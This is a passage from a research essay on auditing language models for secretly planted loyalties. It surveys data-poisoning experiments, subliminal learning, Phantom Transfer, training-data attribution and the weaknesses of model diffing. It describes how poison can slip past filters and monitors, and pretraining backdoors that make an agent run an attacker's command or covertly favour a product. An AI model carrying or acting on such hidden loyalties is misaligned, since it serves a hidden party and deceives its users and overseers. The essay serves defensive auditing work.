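poisoned documents, which means about a 0.3 per cent chance of including any. The auditor would have to draw about 240 million documents for an even chance. Post-training sets are much smaller. The one for the largest OLMo model has 1.7 million documents, and if 250 of them were poisoned, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 77 per cent chance of including at least one.

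If sampling isn't enough, the auditor has to search everything, and false alarms become the main problem. In Lamerton and Roger's most diluted sample, the monitor gave its top rating to two of roughly 97 harmless transcripts, or about 2 per cent. If it performed the same way on a post-training set of one million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 80 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones. Precision would fall from one in three to about one in 250, only because the poison is rarer. In a search of 87 billion documents, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 87 million false alarms, which would take one person 725 years to check at one a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

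Banerjee and Aarne also work out how good a filter would have to be to keep a backdoor out. If it catches a share d of the poisoned documents and 250 must get through, the attacker has to plant

250 / (1 − d)

documents. A filter that catches 99 per cent forces the attacker to plant 25,000 documents, or about 29 million tokens. One that catches 99.9 per cent raises this to 250,000 documents, or about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of the training data. The calculation assumes that the filter never removes harmless text, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. It also assumes that the filter's misses are random. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could write 250 documents that all passed, which is one reason they want developers to keep their filters secret.

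These numbers are worse for a developer, who has to remove nearly all the poisoned documents, than for an auditor, who may need only one clear example. Suppose the attacker plants 250,000 documents to get past the 99.9 per cent filter. The filter catches 249,750 of them, and even if it also flags 87 million harmless documents, about one flagged document in 350 is poisoned. If the developer had kept what the filter removed, an auditor who read 1,000 flagged documents at random would have about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned document. Relying on volume therefore leaves a lot of evidence, but an attacker who tailored a few documents to the filter would leave very little.

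Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to check that nobody has sabotaged a filter. An auditor can also use the share of planted samples that a search finds to estimate its recall, at least for poison that resembles those samples.

### Training data that looks harmless

All of this assumes that a reader can recognise a poisoned example. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting three kinds of poison that readers can't recognise: inductive backdoors, subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer. Each works only under particular conditions, and there are now partial defences against the first two.

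An inductive backdoor arises when a model draws a general conclusion from individually harmless training examples. Betley and colleagues found that training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt a Hitler persona. A monitor that rates one example at a time may miss such an attack because each fact is innocent by itself. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, the Hitler one and one about Israeli dishes. A filter based on unusual word frequencies caught every poisoned example in the Hitler dataset but none in the other. A language model given a full description of the attack caught every poisoned example in both, with almost no false alarms. A reader with the right hypothesis can therefore detect this kind of poison. An auditor could test one plausible principal after another, which would be feasible for post-training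 data but probably not for a pretraining corpus.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. An auditor who searched this data by keyword, or used a monitor to read it, would find only numbers.

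The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a biased teacher model. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points even when the text contradicted it.

The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same base model. The original researchers proved that, in this case, one small enough training step on anything the teacher generates moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. When they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. Developers can easily meet this condition by accident, because they train new models on text that their existing models generated. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model produced each synthetic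 example.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the size of the low-rank adapter and on the system prompt. In their main experiments on open models, transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time under the system prompt from its training, but only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model. The dependence on the system prompt would not prevent the effect if someone trained and deployed a model with the same prompt.

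Most defences against subliminal learning require knowing the trait. Training-data attribution is one option, but Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, found that it filtered out the responsible data only unreliably. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a method that doesn't need the trait. It combines data access with a clean reference. The auditor takes several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks, fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each, and subtracts the base model's weights from each result. The skills in these weight differences should vary from task to task, while the trait should be about equally strong in all of them. The method therefore looks for the most consistent direction:

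û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average weight difference and S measures how much the differences vary in each direction.

Suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 6, so a simple average would point mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely along the trait direction. The auditor can exaggerate this direction in the model's weights and see what changes. In Egan and colleagues' experiments, exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers on unrelated subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

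The method returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, and the researchers present it as a way of screening. A teacher's tone of voice could be as consistent across tasks as its loyalties, so the auditor may find the tone first. The researchers tested only preferences for animals, and a loyalty that appears under rare conditions might not affect every dataset equally.

Phantom Transfer doesn't require a shared base model. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target or that another model flagged as at all favourable to it. The remaining data appeared to teach only brevity, but models from other companies still learned the preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target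 as its favourite after training on data from a Gemma model. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filtered by a model with full knowledge of the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Even when given the target and the method, the filtering model flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. A similar filter, when given the code, had caught every example of a different attack that hid coded signals in ordinary-looking answers. Four programs that look for unusual embeddings also failed to stop Phantom Transfer. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models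 learn similar links between a subject and subtle habits of wording, but they haven't identified the features responsible.

The attack needs a large share of the data, since its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. A few hundred documents in a huge corpus would probably not be enough. An attacker might instead compromise the model that writes a developer's synthetic data, so an auditor has good reason to find out which model that was and test it directly. Gisler and colleagues think such checks may also work against subliminal learning.

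Testing the finished model helps in simple cases. When Draganov and colleagues questioned a model poisoned to favour Reagan, another model flagged a problem in 100 per cent of tests, compared with 30 per cent for a clean model. They also made a conditional version that favoured Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. Direct questioning was much less effective against this version. Petri barely distinguished either poisoned model from a clean one.

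## Can training-data attribution trace a loyalty to the documents that caused it?

A suspicious document in the training data may not have caused the loyalty. Training-data attribution tests whether it did by estimating how much less likely a particular output would have been without the document, or how much more likely if the document had carried more weight in training. Researchers have traced several implanted behaviours to training examples this way. The method is hard to use in a loyalty audit because the calculation starts from the behaviour, which the auditor usually hasn't seen.

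### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct way to test whether a document caused a loyalty is to retrain the model without that document and see what changes. Testing every document in a post-training set of 1.7 million, like the one for the largest OLMo model, would take 1.7 million training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s, use the finished model to estimate what leaving out a document would change, without retraining.

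Write θ for the model's weights and ℓ(z, θ) for its loss on document z, which measures how badly it predicts the text. Suppose training has found the weights θ* with the lowest possible average loss, L. At that point the gradient of L, a list of slopes showing how the loss responds to a small increase in each weight, is zero. Now give document z a small extra weight, ε. The new best weights satisfy

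∇L(θ) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

where ∇ means the gradient. Close to θ*, the gradient of L grows in proportion to the distance moved, Δθ, so it is roughly H · Δθ. Here H is the Hessian, a grid of numbers describing how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement gives

Δθ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The auditor wants to know about an output, so let f be the logarithm of that output's probability. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of f, and dividing by ε, gives the influence of z:

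influence(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the output more likely. Leaving out one of n documents corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Suppose a model has only two weights, ∇f is (2, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.5. Applying H⁻¹ divides the first component by 10 and the second by 0.5. Document A has the gradient (−3, 0), so its influence is 2 × 3/10 = 0.6. Document B has the gradient (−1, −1), so its influence is 2 × 1/10 + 1 × 1/0.5 = 2.2. Without the Hessian, A would have scored 6 and B only 3. A's score falls so much because A affects only the first weight, and the high curvature of 10 means that the rest of the data tightly constrains that weight. If there are 1,000 documents, leaving out B lowers the log-probability by 0.0022, which makes the output about 0.2 per cent less likely.

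The derivation of influence functions assumes that training reached a minimum and that the weights move only slightly, and neither is quite true of a language model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found them unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. The most convincing experiments therefore check the scores by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model.

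### Approximations and their cost

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute. The standard approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices, one computed from the activations entering the layer and the other from the gradients leaving it. For a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the two matrices hold about 34 million numbers, while the layer's exact Hessian would hold about 280 trillion. The auditor needs the model's weights and training data to calculate these matrices.

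Storing gradients is also a problem, because each document's gradient is as large as the model, or about 25 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Gradient projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. The shortened gradients have roughly the same angles between them as the originals. Many studies also save space by fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter and computing gradients only for the adapter.

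Another method, TracIn, drops the Hessian and follows the training run through its saved checkpoints:

score(z) = −Σₜ ηₜ · ∇f(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

where θₜ is the set of weights at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the size of the training steps at that point. Each term estimates how much one training step on z would have changed the output at the time. An auditor needs several checkpoints from the run to use this method in full. There is a cheaper variant that compares gradients at the last checkpoint only. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found it nearly as good as EK-FAC.

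In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. In 2024, researchers at Google used a method called TrackStar to search more than 160 billion tokens of pretraining text for an 8-billion-parameter model. Some newer pretraining studies are smaller but check their results more carefully. *STRIDE* (2026) covers models of up to 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion tokens, and tests its scores against the measured effects of 256 subsets of the data. On the largest model, its scores correlated better with those effects than the scores from a simple word-matching method, which had a correlation of only 0.09. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only about 51 million tokens of text, which the researchers assumed had been in its training data.

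Attribution is easier for fine-tuning sets. Li and colleagues ranked 5,000 examples for a 70-billion-parameter model in about five hours. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found that influence functions took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the Hessian, and their fastest approximation took 57 seconds. At those rates, a post-training set of a million conversations would take 13 days with influence functions or 16 hours with the approximation. The 87 billion documents in Banerjee and Aarne's pretraining example would take about 157 years with the approximation on the same hardware, so an auditor would need many machines or a way to narrow the search first.

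### Tests on implanted behaviours

Li and colleagues tested attribution on a backdoor. They poisoned 5 per cent of 5,000 ordinary instructions by adding the prefix "TY" and changing the sentiment of the answer. After fine-tuning, the prefix triggered the new behaviour more than 99 per cent of the time. For each triggered answer, several methods ranked the training examples, and the researchers measured the percentage of the top ten that were poisoned. Random guessing would score 5 per cent. The gradient methods scored between 1 and 24 per cent, and standard influence functions never scored above about 5 per cent. The researchers' own method, RepT, scored 100 per cent on all three models. It compares examples using the activation at the end of each prompt and the gradient of that activation at the start of the answer.

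This is a very good result, but every query contained the trigger. RepT may partly have detected prompts that began with "TY", and an auditor who knew the trigger could have found the same examples with a keyword search. Also, the main measure was whether the poisoned examples ranked highly, and a high ranking doesn't show that removing them would remove the backdoor.

Emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on bad advice in one field to become harmful in others, is a harder test because the output may have little in common with the examples behind it. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, repeating each experiment 12 times with different random settings. Removing a random fifth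 hardly changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth reduced it to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Using a safety classifier to choose examples by how harmful they looked had much less effect.

Attribution distinguished between examples that all looked bad, but the model was still badly misaligned afterwards. The scores worked best on the model that had produced them, and scores from other model families helped less. This matters for an auditor who has the data but not the suspect model's weights.

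*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies a behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. This behaviour appeared after a stage of post-training that used 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Xiao and Aranguri represented each pair by the difference between the model's activations on the two answers. They computed the same difference between harmful and harmless replies to 150 test prompts and averaged the results. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely their differences matched this average in direction.

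When Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 preference pairs ranked highest by an activation method and retrained the model, harmful replies fell from 7.63 to 2.86 per cent, compared with 6.67 per cent after random removal. Ranking the pairs with a gradient method brought the rate down to 5.78 per cent, and ranking them with a language model that rated toxicity brought it down to 3.61 per cent. Both of these did better than the activation method when only 3,000 pairs were removed. The activation ranking cost about $30, the gradient ranking $320 and the language model ranking $500. This experiment is probably the closest of these to a real audit, because the behaviour had an activation condition and the data came from an ordinary training run. But Xiao and Aranguri had the earlier checkpoint, all the preference data and many examples of the behaviour.

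Simply reading the documents sometimes works better than any of these calculations. In a preliminary test reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 documents to remove, then retrained the model.

| How they chose the documents | Risky-advice documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
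|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations between the two models | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each document | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC was hardly better than chance at reducing misalignment here, although Paulo and colleagues had found it useful. In one of their experiments, where half the advice was good, the safety classifier separated good advice from bad almost perfectly. EK-FAC separated them less well, yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by the classifier. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering several kinds of attribution task, found that no single method was best at all of them. An auditor would do well to try the language model first if the poison is likely to look bad, then use attribution to look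 for what the language model missed.

### When there is no loyal output to explain

All these experiments began with a known behaviour. An auditor needs an output that shows the loyalty to calculate ∇f, so attribution can't detect a loyalty the auditor hasn't already seen. It can help to establish how the loyalty got there, but by then the auditor has already made the most important discovery. This would be a serious problem in auditing the politician-loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built, which rarely showed their loyalty to an auditor who didn't already know the principal.

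Xiao and Aranguri have a partial answer. They gave both checkpoints a random sample of real user prompts and compared the change in each reply with the direction of each training example. Grouping the results revealed several changes that they had not specified in advance, including bolder formatting, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. A person still had to read the groups and decide which mattered. The sample was also small, at about 350 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand activated a loyalty, a sample that size would have only a 30 per cent chance of including such a prompt, and a single case would not form a group.

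An auditor could also invent the output, because the influence formula works for any text, whether or not the model would ever write it. The auditor could write an answer favouring each candidate principal and estimate which documents made it more likely. Extra queries may take little computing time, since Rosser and Lee found that most of EK-FAC's computing time went into an initial step that is the same for every behaviour. They also used invented answers to train their probe, the second most effective method in the table. Another model wrote replies that did or didn't show the behaviour, and the probe learned to tell their activations apart.

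Kowal and colleagues replace the output with a concept. They choose a direction v in the model's activations, such as one for malice, and calculate which examples strengthen it:

influence on concept(z) = ∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where a is the activation on a test prompt. They leave out the minus sign, so the direction of the score needs care. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did. An auditor might use a direction for favouring a particular company, if the model has one.

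These substitutes worked when the researchers knew the behaviour, but the candidates in an audit are only guesses. Ordinary influence functions also tend to favour documents that superficially resemble the query. When Kowal and colleagues queried a violent answer about revenge that mentioned identity checks and privacy, the most influential topics included legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. A query that names a contractor could return ordinary articles about the contractor.

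A contrast between candidates should help. The auditor can set

f = log p("choose contractor A") − log p("choose contractor B")

after the same prompt, so that documents about contracts in general largely cancel out. Paulo and colleagues did something similar by scoring aligned and misaligned answers to the same question with opposite signs. But contractor A may have more favourable press than B for honest reasons, and the auditor would still have to read the top-ranked documents to find out. Every query returns a ranking, including a query about an innocent candidate. If the attacker has deleted the poisoned data, a possibility that *ToxScreen* (2026) raises, the ranking will consist entirely of other documents.

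The invented prompt may also lack the activation condition. If an auditor asked about Lamerton and Roger's politician but left out the user's extreme views, the prompt would describe a situation in which the model was trained to refuse. The poisoned conversations might still rank highly because they favour the same politician, but the researchers tested a monitor on this data, not attribution. For now, invented outputs are a reasonable way to prioritise documents about known candidates, but are unproven for discovering an unknown loyalty.

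### Many documents that teach the same thing

An attacker will usually plant more than one document, which complicates the counterfactual question. Suppose 250 documents together raise the probability of a loyal answer from 1 to 70 per cent, and any 249 of them would raise it to 69.9 per cent. Leaving out any one document lowers the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, because the other 249 have almost the same effect without it. The 250 individual effects add up to 25 points, far less than the 69 points that the documents cause together.

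The experiments suggest that such redundancy is common. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on a random 5 per cent of their bad advice, about 295 examples, and it became slightly more misaligned than the model trained on all of it. In Rosser and Lee's test, EK-FAC left 1,751 risky-advice documents in place, which may partly explain why the model stayed misaligned. There must be another reason too, because the activation method left even more and worked better. Loyalties could have more redundancy than simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 samples to install a backdoor with a fixed trigger, but exposed each of their diluted loyal models to poisoned conversations about 48,000 times.

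Redundancy among poisoned documents is a bigger problem for proving their effect than for finding them. Similar documents have similar gradients, so if one ranks highly, others probably will too, and the auditor may only need to read a few. But an auditor who removes 50 of 250 poisoned documents and retrains may find the loyalty unchanged and wrongly conclude that the 50 were harmless.

Group influence deals with this by scoring and removing related documents together. The simplest version adds up the individual scores, which can still understate the effect, as in the example above, but the auditor can use the totals to compare groups and retrain without the most suspicious one. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to group examples that activated the same feature. On the revenge query, their concept method ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highly. Removing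 the groups it identified as influential changed the model's malice more than removing those identified by ordinary influence functions.

Data can also be grouped by source. Twenty language models wrote the answers in Xiao and Aranguri's preference data, and some were over-represented among the top-ranked examples. Removing everything from the four most over-represented models reduced the rate of harmful replies from 7.63 to 2.33 per cent, or to 1.17 per cent when the four were chosen using a variant of the method. A loyalty audit might group documents by contributor, website or synthetic-data generator, provided the developer recorded where each document came from.

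An auditor with a clean reference model can also train it on a group of suspicious documents and check whether the loyalty appears. This avoids a problem with removing the group from the full dataset, which is that the remaining poison may be enough to cause the loyalty. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on small selections of bad advice, the misalignment rate was as high as 60 per cent for one 5 per cent selection and only 20 per cent for another. Even so, a positive result shows only that the documents can cause the behaviour, since other documents may have caused it in the suspect model.

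### Documents that look unrelated

In principle, attribution can find a harmful document that no reader would suspect, because it scores the document by its effect on the weights. A sequence of numbers could therefore receive a high score for a preference about animals. Kowal and colleagues found some practical support for this with mathematics problems containing deliberate mistakes, which made a model more malicious. Methods based on gradients identified the faulty solutions more reliably than a fast method that only compared activations with a direction for malice, which sometimes failed completely. However, a careful reader could have spotted these mistakes, even without knowing their effect on the model. In subliminal learning, where the data may have no visible fault, attribution has been unreliable for filtering.

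Rosser and Lee's main experiment shows that filtering may achieve little when a behaviour has no obvious source. They trained an OLMo model on a sample of 25,000 post-training documents and studied seven behaviours, including a liberal lean and a tendency to give answers friendly to the Chinese government. For each behaviour, they removed the 10 or 25 per cent of documents that various methods ranked highest for that behaviour. Except for refusals of harmful requests, this rarely reduced the behaviour more than deleting documents at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 per cent did not make the model say it less. When they trained the model on coding problems alone, most of the behaviours still appeared, including the political lean.

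Rosser and Lee considered two explanations. The influence might be spread thinly over nearly all the documents, or the model might have learned the behaviours before this stage, so that almost any training as an assistant would bring them out. They favoured the second, partly because the earlier checkpoint showed many of the same behaviours when they prompted it to respond more like an assistant. The same could happen with a hidden loyalty if the model learned it during pretraining and post-training only made it visible. An auditor who searched only the post-training data would then find no document responsible for the loyalty, even if the attribution was accurate.

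## What happens when the reference model already carries the loyalty?

Rosser and Lee suspected that their model had already learned most of the behaviours they were tracing before the stage of training they searched. Model diffing has a similar weakness. It removes whatever two models have in common, including any loyalty that was already in the reference. Researchers have shown that simple hidden behaviours planted through pretraining data can survive ordinary post-training, so an auditor can't assume that a base model is clean. An earlier checkpoint is more likely to be clean, but it also differs from the suspect model in many more ways unrelated to the loyalty.

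### How a loyalty cancels out

In the earlier three-number example, the clean reference computed (2, 1, 0), the suspect model computed (2, 1, 3), and the loyalty was the 3. Suppose instead that the reference was already loyal and computed (2, 1, 3), and that honest training afterwards changed only the second number. Then

(2, 2, 3) − (2, 1, 3) = (0, 1, 0)

The auditor finds the honest change and no sign of the loyalty, although the suspect model is as loyal as before.

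If the reference carries only part of the loyalty, a weak trace survives:

(2, 1, 3) − (2, 1, 2) = (0, 0, 1)

This is a third of what a clean reference would have shown, and an auditor could easily miss it among legitimate changes. Later training might also weaken a loyalty, say from 3 to 2, which gives a difference of (0, 0, −1). This still lies along the loyalty's axis, but points in the opposite direction. Diff Mining lists the tokens whose logits rose, so it would miss this unless the auditor swapped the two models and ran it again.

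More generally, let hₜ be the activation at checkpoint t on some fixed text. If the developer saved the reference at checkpoint r and finished training at T, then

h_T − h_r = (h_{r+1} − h_r) + (h_{r+2} − h_{r+1}) + … + (h_T − h_{T−1})

Every term on the right is a change that happened after r, and the difference in weights also contains only such changes. Finding no difference is therefore evidence only about the training between the two checkpoints, not about earlier training. Even for that period, it is evidence against a loyalty only to the extent that the method could have detected one.

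More elaborate methods have the same problem. If a feature has the same direction in both models, a crosscoder gives it a relative norm of 0.5 and so labels the loyalty as shared. Contrastive Decoding Diffing made a company's name more likely because the reference rarely produced it. If both models give the name a probability of 0.05, its weight is 0.05²/0.05 = 0.05, and it gets no boost. Comparing replies also fails if the assistant recommended the contractor in 30 per cent of its answers both before and after post-training.

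The loyalty doesn't always cancel completely, because a reference can contain a loyalty that isn't yet active. Suppose the third number is the product of a and b, where pretraining sets a to 3 and post-training changes b from 0 to 1. The reference computes 3 × 0 = 0 and the suspect computes 3 × 1 = 3. The activations differ by (0, 0, 3), just as they would with a clean reference, but the weights differ only in b. An auditor who compared the weights would find the change that activated the loyalty, but not the loyalty itself. Comparing the activations would reveal the loyalty, but the auditor might conclude that it came entirely from post-training and search the wrong data for its source.

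### How a reference becomes contaminated

Poisoning pretraining data is the easiest way for an outsider to plant a loyalty, because developers collect much of that data from the public web. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model trained on the text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails. Zhang, Rando and colleagues estimated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that someone who tampered with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27 per cent of the OLMo models' pretraining data. Once a model has learned from such text, every later checkpoint, including the base model, is a contaminated reference.

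An attacker might also prepare a disposition in pretraining and activate it in post-training. The document-trained models in AuditBench suggest that the second step might only need to tell the model who it is, since they behave as their documents describe once a prompt identifies them as PRISM-4. If those documents had been part of pretraining, the later training could have looked like ordinary instruction about the assistant's identity, and a comparison with the base model might have shown only a new name.

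The third route is training data written by a compromised model, which could pass on that model's loyalty through subliminal learning. If the text goes into pretraining, the new base model may inherit the loyalty, which would make it a poor reference. The developer's previous release would be a poor reference too if it wrote the text, because it would have the same loyalty and comparing the two releases would show nothing unusual.

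The last route requires no action against the audited model. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a publicly released model for a government department, and the department asks an auditor to compare the result with the public release. The comparison can show whether the contractor added a loyalty, which may be what the department wants to know. But if the public release already had a loyalty, the contractor's model probably has it too, and a comparison that finds nothing would give the department false confidence.

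### Hidden behaviours planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether poison in pretraining data survives post-training. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then turned them into assistants with clean data. Three of their four attacks used a trigger. One made the model write gibberish, one made it repeat its prompt, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, used no trigger and trained the model to favour one product over another, or to state a false fact, whenever someone asked for that comparison.

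All but the harmful-request attack had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack made some models answer every triggered prompt with gibberish, and it persisted even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned. Belief manipulation is the closest of the four to a loyalty. If a printer manufacturer planted a preference for its own printers, the model would promote them without telling anyone. But the poisoned documents contained the same comparisons as the tests, in different words, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would favour the manufacturer in any other situation. The researchers also measured success by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, not by counting how often the model recommended the product in its own replies.

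The 250 documents in Banerjee and Aarne's estimate come from experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that again taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

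Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they did not test whether the behaviour would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, they resumed the pretraining of an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. This may be good news for developers, but it means that an auditor's reference model could carry more of a behaviour than the finished model does, which would reverse the sign of the difference between them.

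Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a behaviour planted in pretraining through to a working agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used clean data to train them to operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a program of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on the target's machine.

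When given the natural trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent for the rare string. Allowing 32 attempts favours the attacker, because a command with a 1 per cent chance of appearing on each attempt would appear at least once in 28 per cent of sets of 32. But models without the poison never produced the command. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of clean prompts either, and their general abilities matched those of the clean models, so an ordinary evaluation would have found nothing wrong.

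The base models rarely showed the backdoor. The researchers think this is because these models had not yet learned the conversation format in which the tests presented the trigger. The backdoor appeared after the first stage of post-training, which used only clean data, and later stages hardly changed it. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the backdoor rate was 92.0 per cent after that first stage. An auditor who tested the base model's behaviour could therefore have declared it clean, even when using the right trigger. An auditor who compared the base model's replies with the finished agent's would have seen a clear difference and could have wrongly blamed post-training.

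| Planted behaviour | When it appears | After clean post-training | Distance from a loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | After a trigger | Survived for Zhang and colleagues; Souly and colleagues did not test this | Far: favours no particular actor |
| Switching to German | After a trigger | Not tested; faded during further clean pretraining | Far: favours no particular actor |
| Complying with harmful requests | After a trigger | No measurable effect | Far: helps anyone who knows the trigger |
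| Repeating the prompt | After a trigger | Survived | Fairly far: could help an attacker steal information, but the response is fixed |
| Running an attacker's command | After a trigger | Survived, mostly with the natural trigger | Closer: serves the attacker directly, but always with the same command |
| Preferring a product | When someone asks for the comparison | Survived | Closest: favours one party, but only in comparisons like those in the poison |

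None of these models generated its own strategy for helping anyone. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining could plant behaviour that is more than a memorised string, such as a coding agent adapting a hidden flaw to each program it edits. The experiments also don't show how many documents a loyalty would need, because the figure of 250 comes from a very simple behaviour. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents for the rare trigger in a single training run, and the agent ran the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts.

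Other evidence suggests that broad dispositions can form early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who traced directions for personality traits, including sycophancy (a tendency to please the user), through pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the post-trained models. Another study it cites found that OLMo 2 began deferring to answers suggested in the prompt within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. A third found that base models rarely gave up a correct answer just because a user challenged it, and that this habit appeared after post-training. Comparing a finished model with its base would probably reveal the habit of giving up correct answers but hide much of the deference to suggested ones, though both are forms of sycophancy. These traits arose by accident, so they are only indirect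 evidence about planted loyalties.

Hu and colleagues also compared poisoned documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations with ones that described it in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix. With the natural trigger, descriptions led to the 92.7 per cent success rate, compared with only 3.2 per cent for demonstrations. On AuditBench, models trained on descriptions were also easier to audit. If that holds for pretraining too, descriptions, the more durable kind of poison, could leave a model able to describe its own loyalty. An auditor who doubts the reference model could then have either it or the audited model complete many varied texts about the assistant and check whether a principal's name keeps coming up.

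### An untested case

I know of no published test of model diffing on a loyalty instilled in pretraining, though one may exist. The usual experiments can't show how serious the problem is because they add the behaviour after the reference model is fixed. Lamerton and Roger instilled their loyalty by fine-tuning, and their definition of a narrow secret loyalty requires that the baseline model not have it. All ten model organisms that Kassem and colleagues used also learned their behaviour after the reference, as did the models in AuditBench. The success rates in these studies were therefore measured against a reference that the researchers knew lacked the behaviour.

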